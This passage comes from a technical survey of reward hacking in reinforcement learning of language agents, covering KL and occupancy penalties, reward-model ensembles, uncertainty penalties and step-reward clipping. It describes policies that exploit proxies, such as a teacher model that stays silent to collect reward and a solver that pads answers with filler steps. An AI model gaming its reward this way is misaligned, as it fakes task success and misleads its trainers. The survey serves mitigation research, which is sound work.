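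A penalty computed on histories from old trajectories, like Choudhury's, does not even provide this limit. Suppose the agent is in the bathroom in 1% of the stored histories, and the new policy's actions there differ from the reference policy's by 3 nats. Those histories add 0.03 nats to the average penalty. If the new policy spends a quarter of its turns in the bathroom, the same difference adds 0.75 nats to the average over its own trajectories, 25 times as much. Choudhury retrains on new trajectories after each iteration, which corrects the share of bathroom histories, but only after the policy has changed.

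### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, an agent controls insulin doses under a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each moment and still push glucose levels far outside the healthy range over time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this example in *Correlated Proxies* to argue for penalizing changes in *state occupancy*, meaning how often a policy reaches each situation over whole trajectories.

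Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its turns on which policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, with less weight on later turns. Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies by the chi-squared divergence of these shares:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the reference policy's behaviour. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the trained policy's gains in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

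$$G\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$. When the occupancy shifts, the average of this remainder can rise by at most the square root. A policy whose proxy reward rises by more than that must therefore have improved the true reward, although some problems have no such policy.

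Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than KL does. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, the KL divergence is 1.06 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. With $r=0.8$, the deduction is 60 standard deviations of the proxy reward. Raising the microwave's probability from 50% to 90% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.64 and a deduction of 0.48 standard deviations. Chi-squared divergence also heavily penalizes good actions that the reference policy hardly ever took.

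Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on changes in actions can't in general guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, a policy doubles its small chance of moving to a bad state that it can never leave. It is penalized only until it moves, but it receives the inflated score on every later turn. This is a realistic concern for agents with step rewards.

They tested the penalties in four multi-turn environments. In the traffic simulator, for instance, an agent controls some of the cars, and the proxy reward is average speed. Without a penalty, the agent blocked the on-ramps so that the cars already on the highway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method (higher is better):

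| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

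In the glucose simulator, the KL penalty on actions prevented disastrous results but did not improve on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalties closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. In the traffic simulator, the KL penalty on actions already worked well. These results use the best coefficients, and finding them required the true reward.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) finds that, in small grid games, often no penalty coefficient ranks a good policy first. It compares a safe starting policy, a good policy trained on the true reward, and one that exploits the proxy. Suppose these have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and occupancy divergences of 0, 2 and 3. The good policy beats the safe one only if the coefficient is below 0.5 and beats the exploiting one only if it is above 2, so no coefficient works. With one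 type of policy and a chi-squared penalty, a suitable coefficient existed in all ten runs of one game and in none of the runs of the other three. However, the test ranks only three finished policies, and training with the penalty might find a better compromise.

### Occupancy penalties for language agents

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate occupancy with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the current policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. Training then subtracts from each reward a penalty that is larger when the discriminator's output marks the situation and action as more typical of the current policy. Their method collects new trajectories from both policies in every iteration, which takes a lot of compute when each trajectory is thousands of tokens from a large model. Their one experiment with a language model used single answers, for which occupancy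 and action penalties are the same.

They expected the two penalties to differ for multi-turn language agents, but that depends on what counts as a situation. If a situation is the agent's whole history, only one sequence of actions leads to it, and the probabilities of the environment's replies cancel as before. The KL divergence of the occupancies is then the sum of the divergences at each turn, with less weight on later turns. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions then gains nothing unless the developer also switches to chi-squared divergence.

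A more practical approach may be to group histories into broad situations, such as "reading a login page" or "past turn 25 with no answer saved", and penalize the agent for visiting them more or less often than the reference policy does. This penalty would ignore changes in wording, so it could be strong without preventing the agent from writing better commands. It might have caught the video editor that kept inspecting footage. The developer could estimate how often each group occurs just by counting visits, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does in environments with discrete states and actions. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and the penalty would miss any exploit that doesn't change how often the agent visits them.

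### A reference policy that makes bad behaviour likely

Even a perfect measure of drift helps only if the reference policy is a good one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior with the reference policy as the prior. If the prior gives a bad behaviour a reasonable probability, a high learned reward can make that behaviour dominant in the posterior.

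Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is likely when the reference policy is a model trained to imitate people. Imitation training penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to things they never do. If experts never examine the mug and the imitating model does so 1% of the time, the experts diverge from the model by only 0.01 nats. A trained policy that examines the mug 80% of the time diverges from the model by 3.2 nats, but its divergence from the experts is infinite.

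Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could explain the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. If event $E$ has never happened, adding the instruction "if $E$ happens, start maximizing reward" to any of these programs doesn't change how well it fits the data. When the instruction adds $b$ bits, the modified program therefore keeps at least $2^{-b}$ of the original's weight. Once $E$ happens, a policy can switch to near-maximal reward while adding only about $b\log 2$ nats of KL divergence from the imitator, however many turns remain. For a 20-bit instruction, that is about 14 nats.

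More training data barely helps. The bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, which grows extremely slowly as data is added. An agent that browses the web or runs code will regularly encounter pages and error messages unlike any in its training data.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a policy built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral itself. After each student reply, a learned sentiment model gave the policy a step reward between 0 and 1. Ordinary KL penalties either failed to restrain the policy or prevented it from learning, so the researchers built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

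With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, because after those, more empty turns were likely under the reference model too. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 84.7% with the 10-nat policy.

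When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the total KL budget the same, the average divergence per token fell. Silences were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and they became more frequent with 20, so a low average per token is not evidence that an agent is behaving normally. The researchers also doubt that the teacher kept saying nothing in even one in 22,000 ($\approx e^{10}$) of the conversations Mixtral learned from, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

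The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem would require silence to be simple because it maximized reward, but silence was simple for another reason. A sentiment score is also a crude reward for teaching, and a PRM trained on task success might not give silence such a high score.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose three models give "examine mug 2" probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and "heat mug 2" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The cautious policy then uses 0 for examining the mug and 0.5 for heating it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, the cautious policy never gives an action a higher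 probability than the trusted people would. A KL limit relative to this policy is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the people.

The ideal version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

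## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Cohen and colleagues' cautious reference policy gives each action the lowest probability that any of several models assigns to it. Developers can be similarly cautious about rewards by using an ensemble of reward models. If the models make different mistakes, an action that exploits one model's mistake will usually get a lower score from the others.

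### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ models, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance:

$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_\lambda=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2$$

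Suppose three PRMs score "examine mug 2" at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.70 and the minimum is 0.40. The scores differ from the mean by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so the variance is about 0.047. With $\lambda=0.5$, the third rule gives about 0.68.

A single model with a large overestimate can raise the mean, so the mean is not conservative. The minimum exceeds the true reward only if every model overestimates it, but one model's underestimate can make it too low. The variance penalty lies between them, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A common variant subtracts the standard deviation instead.

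If all three PRMs score "heat mug 2" at 0.65, the rules disagree about which action is better:

| Rule | "examine mug 2" | "heat mug 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The variance penalty reverses the ranking only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.07. Online DPO uses only the ranking, so a penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ would have no effect on this pair.

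### A smaller KL penalty with five models

Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the true reward, a policy of 1.4 billion, and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data and differing only in random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

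With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, optimizing the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized reward caused no overoptimization, but optimizing its mean reward did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse. Under the bound given earlier, a coefficient of 0.2 allows the optimal policy at most 5 nats of KL divergence per unit of reward gained, while 0.01 allows up to 100, so the ensemble left the policy much more room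 to improve. The mean again performed worse, and in the noisy runs it worked best with a coefficient of 0.1.

When the policy trained on the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, so the policy was moving toward answers on which the models disagreed. A variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ limited this growth to about 20%.

The results were not very sensitive to $\lambda$. An ensemble of four models did about as well as one of five, but three models did noticeably worse. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were as large as the policy. But Coste and colleagues never retrained their reward models during policy training, and they leave open whether an ensemble would help as much with retraining. That question matters for methods like Choudhury's, which train a new PRM in every iteration.

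### Errors that all the models share

Changing the seed makes the models fit the data differently, but it can't correct a mistake that the data or the pretrained model leads all of them to make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

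On data like the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for scoring summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, including on answers that models from other runs scored much lower.

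Ensembles built from different pretraining runs were more useful than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seeds. With best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged answers chosen by the mean of a pretraining ensemble to be better than the original policy's answers in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. In PPO training, the judge's scores eventually fell in many runs with single models or fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the reward models were the smallest ones. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have scored the answers too highly. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those data, showed more reward hacking.

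Even the pretraining ensembles failed to stop several exploits, because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Write each score as the true reward $r^*$ plus an error $b$ that all models share and an error $e_i$ specific to model $i$:

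$$R_i=r^*+b+e_i$$

If the specific errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $k$ models reduces the variance from these errors to $\sigma^2/k$ but leaves the shared error $b$ unchanged. The variance among the models depends only on $\sigma^2$, so an uncertainty penalty can't detect $b$. Taking the minimum across models helps only if some model's specific error is negative enough to offset $b$. Training the policy makes this worse because an ensemble reduces the reward from exploiting specific errors, which leaves the policy to exploit the shared ones.

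Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases that are hard to classify but close to the training data, and to underestimate it for cases far from that data, where a policy ends up after long optimization.

Their results were more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, possibly because they used human preferences, which may contain more systematic biases than gold-model labels with random flips. Another possible reason is that they compared policies trained roughly to convergence, while the earlier experiments tracked policies during training, when a policy may not yet have fully exploited its reward model. The minimum, which did well in the earlier experiments, did worse here than the other combination rules, while the plain mean was usually at or near the top.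 The diversity of the models seems to matter more than the rule for combining them.

Ensembles of models trained on pairs of answers also need a way to keep the models' scores comparable. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 10, the minimum is the first model's score for both answers, and the second model's preference has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the same correction because the constants would also inflate the standard deviation. PRMs that predict a success rate don't have this problem, but the version that Choudhury trained to rank pairs of actions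 would.

### Combining scores over a whole trajectory

Scoring every step raises a question that doesn't come up with single answers, namely whether to take the minimum at each step or over whole trajectories. Two models and two steps are enough to show the difference:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Minimum at each step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

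Both reward models give a total of 1.2, so the minimum of the totals is 1.2. Taking the minimum at each step and then summing gives 0.6. The sum of the minima can never exceed the minimum of the sums, and the gap tends to grow with the number of steps.

For example, suppose five models score each of 30 steps, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent across models and steps. The lowest of the five scores at a step is on average about 0.12 below their mean, so summing the lowest score at each step reduces the total by about 3.5. Summing each model's scores first and then taking the lowest total reduces it by only about 0.64, because each model's errors partly cancel across steps. If each model is instead too high or too low by the same amount at every step, its errors don't cancel, and both methods reduce the total by about 3.5.

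The variance penalty behaves differently, because the sum of the variances at each step can be larger or smaller than the variance of the totals. In the table, the variances at the two steps add up to 0.18, while the variance of the totals is zero. If errors are independent across steps, the two are equal on average. If errors persist over 30 steps, the variance of the totals is 30 times the sum of the variances at each step. A penalty computed one step at a time can therefore miss that one model rates an entire way of working far higher than the others do.

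*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents need an estimate of joint uncertainty over the whole trajectory, and notes that most research on language models covers only the uncertainty of a single answer. But a penalty on the total doesn't identify which step caused the disagreement, and step-level feedback is the reason for using a PRM. One compromise would be to take every step score from the ensemble member that gives the trajectory the lowest total reward. This keeps a separate reward for each step without combining the lowest step scores from different models, but it could still miss an exploit at one step if the chosen model overrated that step.

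(The minimum over models is also different from the minimum over steps, which *Stop Summation* (2025) uses to assign credit in mathematical reasoning. That method relies on the lowest step score of a single PRM and doesn't measure disagreement.)

### Why a coefficient from chat training may be too small

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Chat reward models usually have no fixed range, whereas a PRM that predicts success gives scores between 0 and 1. The variance of a PRM ensemble's scores can't exceed 0.25, which occurs when half the models give 0 and half give 1, so at $\lambda=0.5$ the deduction is at most 0.125. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.005.

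If an exploit completely fools one of five PRMs, so that the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16. Subtracting the variance times $\lambda=0.5$ leaves a reward of 0.12, so the policy still gains from the exploit. If the same scores ran from 0 to 10, the mean would be 2, the variance 16 and the reward −6. A developer would have to raise $\lambda$ to 5 to get an equally strong penalty on the 0-to-1 scale. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this dependence on scale.

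A large $\lambda$ causes a different problem when the agent receives the sum of its step rewards. With $\lambda=5$, the exploit above earns −0.6, but so does a good action that only one PRM scores highly. An agent in an unfamiliar part of a task could then receive a negative reward on every turn, which gives it an incentive to end the task early.

Ensembles also do little against repetition. If three PRMs score a useless action at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimum is 0.1, and repeating the action twenty times adds 2 to the summed step reward. With a weight of $\alpha=0.1$, this adds 0.2 to the total reward, a fifth of the reward for completing the task. Disagreement lowers the reward for each repetition, but repetition still increases the total as long as every model gives a positive score. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a related exploit without an ensemble, in which a policy wrote more and more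 steps after step scores became part of its reward.

GRPO can also cancel part of the penalty, because subtracting the group's average reward removes any deduction that all the attempts share. If a task is so unusual that the PRMs disagree equally about every attempt, the penalty has no effect on training.

### Choudhury's ensemble of process reward models

Choudhury trained an ensemble of PRMs, each on a different partition of the data, to try to detect declines like the one in his ALFWorld run without measuring the success rate, which is hard to do at scale. The PRMs' scores all rose, despite the different training data. He describes the attempt in one sentence and gives neither the number of PRMs nor the spread of their scores.

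This is evidence that the scores are a poor warning sign, even when they come from several models. It also suggests the PRMs shared some errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues would predict. The partitions all contain trajectories from the same policy, so behaviour that was rare in one was probably rare in all of them. The PRMs presumably also started from the same Llama model, since Choudhury fine-tuned that model for his other PRMs.

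However, scores can all rise while moving apart. If three PRMs' scores go from 0.6 each to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, their standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.12. In Coste and colleagues' chat experiments, the variance among the models' scores more than doubled when the policy was trained on their mean. In ALFWorld, the spread might have given a warning that the individual scores did not.

Choudhury did not report training a policy on the minimum of the PRMs' scores or on a reward with an uncertainty penalty, so the attempt doesn't show that conservative training on an ensemble fails. If the PRMs disagreed about the harmful actions, such training could have favoured other actions well before the decline began.

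Partitioning the data may also have weakened the ensemble. Splitting 10,000 trajectories into five equal parts would leave 2,000 in each, less than one attempt per training game, and the success-rate labels were already noisy with three attempts per game. Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because training on less data made the models worse. It isn't obvious which choice is better for an agent, because training every PRM on the full dataset makes each one more accurate but also exposes them all to the same chance errors in the labels.

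It is also unclear which situations the PRMs scored. The rising scores came from validation data, and policy training used stored histories. If the validation data were stored histories too, the PRMs never scored the new situations the policy reached when it played whole games. No rule for combining scores can respond to disagreement in situations the models don't score, so a test of an ensemble should have it score complete trajectories from the current policy.

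### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

Five separate PRMs of three billion parameters take about 30 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and each has to process the agent's growing history. Pretraining five different models takes far more compute. Most methods that need less memory and compute train one large network with several small output layers, called heads. *RewardUQ* uses the mean and standard deviation of the heads' outputs, and keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads don't all become the same. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that heads reduced reward hacking less than ensembles whose members each have their own low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the network. This fits the finding that shared pretraining causes shared errors, because heads share the fine-tuned network as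 well.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, applied the idea to PRMs. They attached 20 heads to a model of about 8 billion parameters that solves problems with images, which added only 0.48% to its size. Each head includes a small random network that stays fixed during training, to keep the heads different. A further network then learns, from data that the heads did not see, how much weight $w_i$ each head deserves for a given partial solution. Finally, the method shifts weight toward low scores:

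$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R_i/\eta}\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R_i/\eta}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how cautious the result is. With equal weights and the 0.05 that Qiao and colleagues chose, the result is close to the minimum when the scores differ widely and close to the mean when they differ only slightly. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.40 to two decimals, while scores of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68 give 0.695, compared with a mean of 0.70.

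On four benchmarks, using the PRM to choose among 16 solutions gave the following average accuracy:

| PRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single PRM | 54.96% |
| Plain mean of the heads | 55.35% |
| Learned weights, no shift toward low scores | 55.7% |
| Full method, $\eta=0.05$ | 56.50% |
| Full method, $\eta=0.001$ | 55.85% |

Too much caution made the choices worse. The differences were small, though, and results on single benchmarks varied by roughly half a point to a point between training seeds. The experiment tested only selection from a fixed policy, and Gao, Xu and colleagues showed that a reward model that works well for selection can still be a bad training target. Published experiments that train an agent on pessimistic step rewards from an ensemble are hard to find.

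Qiao and colleagues also separate two sources of error that matter for agents. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the PRM's training labels and $\pi_2$ the policy it now scores. The error of a score $R$ is then

$$R-Q^{\pi_2}=\left(R-Q^{\pi_1}\right)+\left(Q^{\pi_1}-Q^{\pi_2}\right)$$

The first part is the PRM's error about the old policy, and disagreement among the heads can reveal some of it. The second part is the real difference between the two policies. The heads can agree perfectly and still miss this difference, because they all learned from $\pi_1$.

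Qiao and colleagues point out that PRM labels often come from a stronger policy than the one being scored. The PRM's scores are then too high, and shifting them down can correct this. But as successful training improves the agent's policy, the old success rates become too low, and lowering the scores further makes them less accurate. If overoptimization then makes the policy worse, the scores become too high again. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction works in only one direction and works best when overestimation dominates.

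### Uncertainty from a single model

A PRM can also predict a distribution instead of one number. BetaPRM, an earlier method that Qiao and colleagues used for comparison, predicts a mean success rate and a concentration, which together define a Beta distribution. For a mean of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 at a concentration of 4 and 0.05 at a concentration of 99. BetaPRM reached 55.65% in the same test, slightly better than the plain mean of 20 heads. Another method, QR-PRM, predicts quantiles of the success rate. A developer can use the 10% quantile as a cautious score, but calibrating the method requires fresh attempts from the current policy.

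*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a predicted reward distribution during reinforcement learning on single answers. It estimates each reward's uncertainty by comparing its distribution with those of recent answers, then subtracts $\lambda$ times that uncertainty from the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* gets its cautious scores by fine-tuning the reward model against a policy that picks the highest-scoring of several answers. This trains the reward model to lower the scores that this selection exploits. The trained model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

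A more direct approach measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model once. Unlike an ensemble, the method doesn't depend on several models extrapolating differently.

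They tested it by choosing among up to 512 answers to each question. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers many kinds of reasoning. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems:

| Choice based on | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 answers | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
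| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, no reward | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked almost as well on GSM8K and much better on BIG-Bench Hard. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, which a KL penalty also discourages. The experiment used whole answers from a fixed policy, so it doesn't rule out that a policy could learn, over many updates, to write answers that look typical but score too high.

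### Unfamiliar but good actions

All these methods can penalize a good action because it is new. Suppose the microwave is missing and the agent learns to heat the mug on the stove. Three PRMs trained on few such cases might score this action 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, while all three might give a familiar but useless action 0.5. Taking the minimum score then ranks the useless action higher. Yu and colleagues criticize limits on the whole distribution of answers for blocking good answers that are slightly unusual. Their penalty on individual answers is more selective, but it also rises with unfamiliarity, whatever the cause.

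This is a bigger problem for agents than for chat assistants, because an agent that improves will reach situations the earlier policy never reached. For example, a web agent that learns to get past the login page reaches pages missing from the PRM's training data. A strong uncertainty penalty on those pages could teach it to stay on the login page.

An outcome can be uncertain even when the PRMs agree. Before the agent opens a shelf, its chance of finding the mug may really be 50%. If every PRM gives 0.5, there is no reason to lower the reward. A penalty based on how close a single score is to 0.5 would lower it anyway, which would discourage the agent from searching. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) measures both uncertainty about the outcome and disagreement among heads, and finds that they complement each other. It uses them to choose which solutions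 to label, where a wrong choice only adds an unnecessary label.

Some agent methods reward uncertainty. Zhang et al. (2026), in *SELAUR*, add a reward on failed attempts for steps where the policy was uncertain, so that the agent still learns from failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an uncertainty term can act as an exploration bonus or a penalty, depending on its sign. The policy's uncertainty about which action to take is different from a PRM's uncertainty about an action's value, but the two will often occur together in new situations. A developer who rewards the first and penalizes the second may be pushing the agent both toward and away from those situations.

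A developer can instead use disagreement between the PRMs to decide where to collect new data. When their scores for the stove step differ, the developer can run the policy several times from that point and count how often the hot mug ends up in the cabinet. These runs take compute, but they can show whether the step deserved its high score, and the developer can then train the PRMs on the results.

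## Clipping and other bounds on the step reward

When step rewards are positive and training adds them up, an agent can still gain by taking extra steps, even with an uncertainty penalty. Several methods bound the step reward to prevent this. Most experiments on these methods are in mathematics.

### Padding a solution to collect more scores

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the MATH benchmark. They used PPO with weights of 5 on the outcome reward and 1 on the PRM's step scores, and a KL coefficient of 0.1. The PRM had learned from hard labels, so its score for a step was roughly the probability that the solution so far could still lead to the right answer. With the outcome reward alone, accuracy rose from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training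 questions and fell further in later passes.

One problem was to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these low scores were positive, each extra step raised the total reward. It reached 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

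The KL penalty was too weak to stop this. At a coefficient of 0.1, a nonsense step with a score of 0.13 increases the net reward unless it diverges from the reference policy by more than 1.3 nats. Such a large divergence becomes unlikely once the solution contains a long run of these steps, because the reference policy would then probably continue the pattern.

A more accurate PRM would not have solved the problem either. If a half-finished solution has an 80% chance of success, adding a harmless filler sentence leaves that chance at 80%. A perfect PRM would therefore score the filler 0.8, and summing the step scores would count the same future success again.

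Gao and colleagues also tested simpler fixes by inserting nonsense or repeated text into a correct solution and recomputing its reward. Padding could still raise the total reward when each step carried a penalty. Dividing each score by the number of steps limited the total, but repeating the last sentence often enough still gave a higher reward than the original solution. Dividing by the number of steps can also encourage solutions with too few steps. In *ScalePRM*, a policy trained this way wrote its entire solution as one step, because a single correct step earned a perfect score. Standardizing the scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the decline, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

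### Reward clipping in chat training

The idea of capping rewards is older than PRMs. *ODIN* (2024), a study of chat models that learn to write needlessly long answers, traces it back to Mnih and colleagues' 2015 work on game-playing agents. For a chat answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the clipped reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}\big(r(x,y),-c,c\big)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

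Clipping counts any score above $c$ as $c$, so the policy gains nothing from pushing the score higher. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a well-chosen $c$ led to better answers of about the original length. $c$ needed careful tuning, because at $c=1$ one of the training methods could no longer learn from the better answers. With clipping on, the strength of the KL penalty made little difference.

Capping each step reward doesn't cap the total, as it would for a chat answer that gets only one reward. A PRM that scores between 0 and 1 already satisfies $c=1$, yet the padded solution above still received a total reward of more than 140. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained a step reward model alongside the policy on school mathematics, the clipping range had little effect on accuracy, which was 57% with a range of −1 to 1,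 52% with −10 to 10, and 58% without clipping.

PPO's clipping works on something else entirely. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ its advantage, the amount by which it did better than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\}$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO's objective gives no further incentive to make a good action more likely once its probability has grown by 20%. But if the reward model overrates the action, the error remains in $A$, and the next batch of data measures the 20% from the new probability. An action's probability could rise from 1% to more than 50% in 22 such rounds. Unlike reward clipping, which limits the reward from an exploit, PPO's clipping limits only how fast the policy moves toward it.

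Slowing the policy's movement with a smaller PPO clipping range $\epsilon$ can still help. In *ODIN*, this improved the best results by about 2.5 points on a scale where 50 means parity with the original model, although the pattern was harder to interpret when rewards were clipped too. PPO's clipping has no effect if training uses each batch for only one update, because the old and new probabilities are then equal.

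### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two bounds that limit the total as well as the single step. Let $p_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose something. Delta takes the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1}&k<K-1\\ p_k&k=K-1\\ 0&k=K\end{cases}$$

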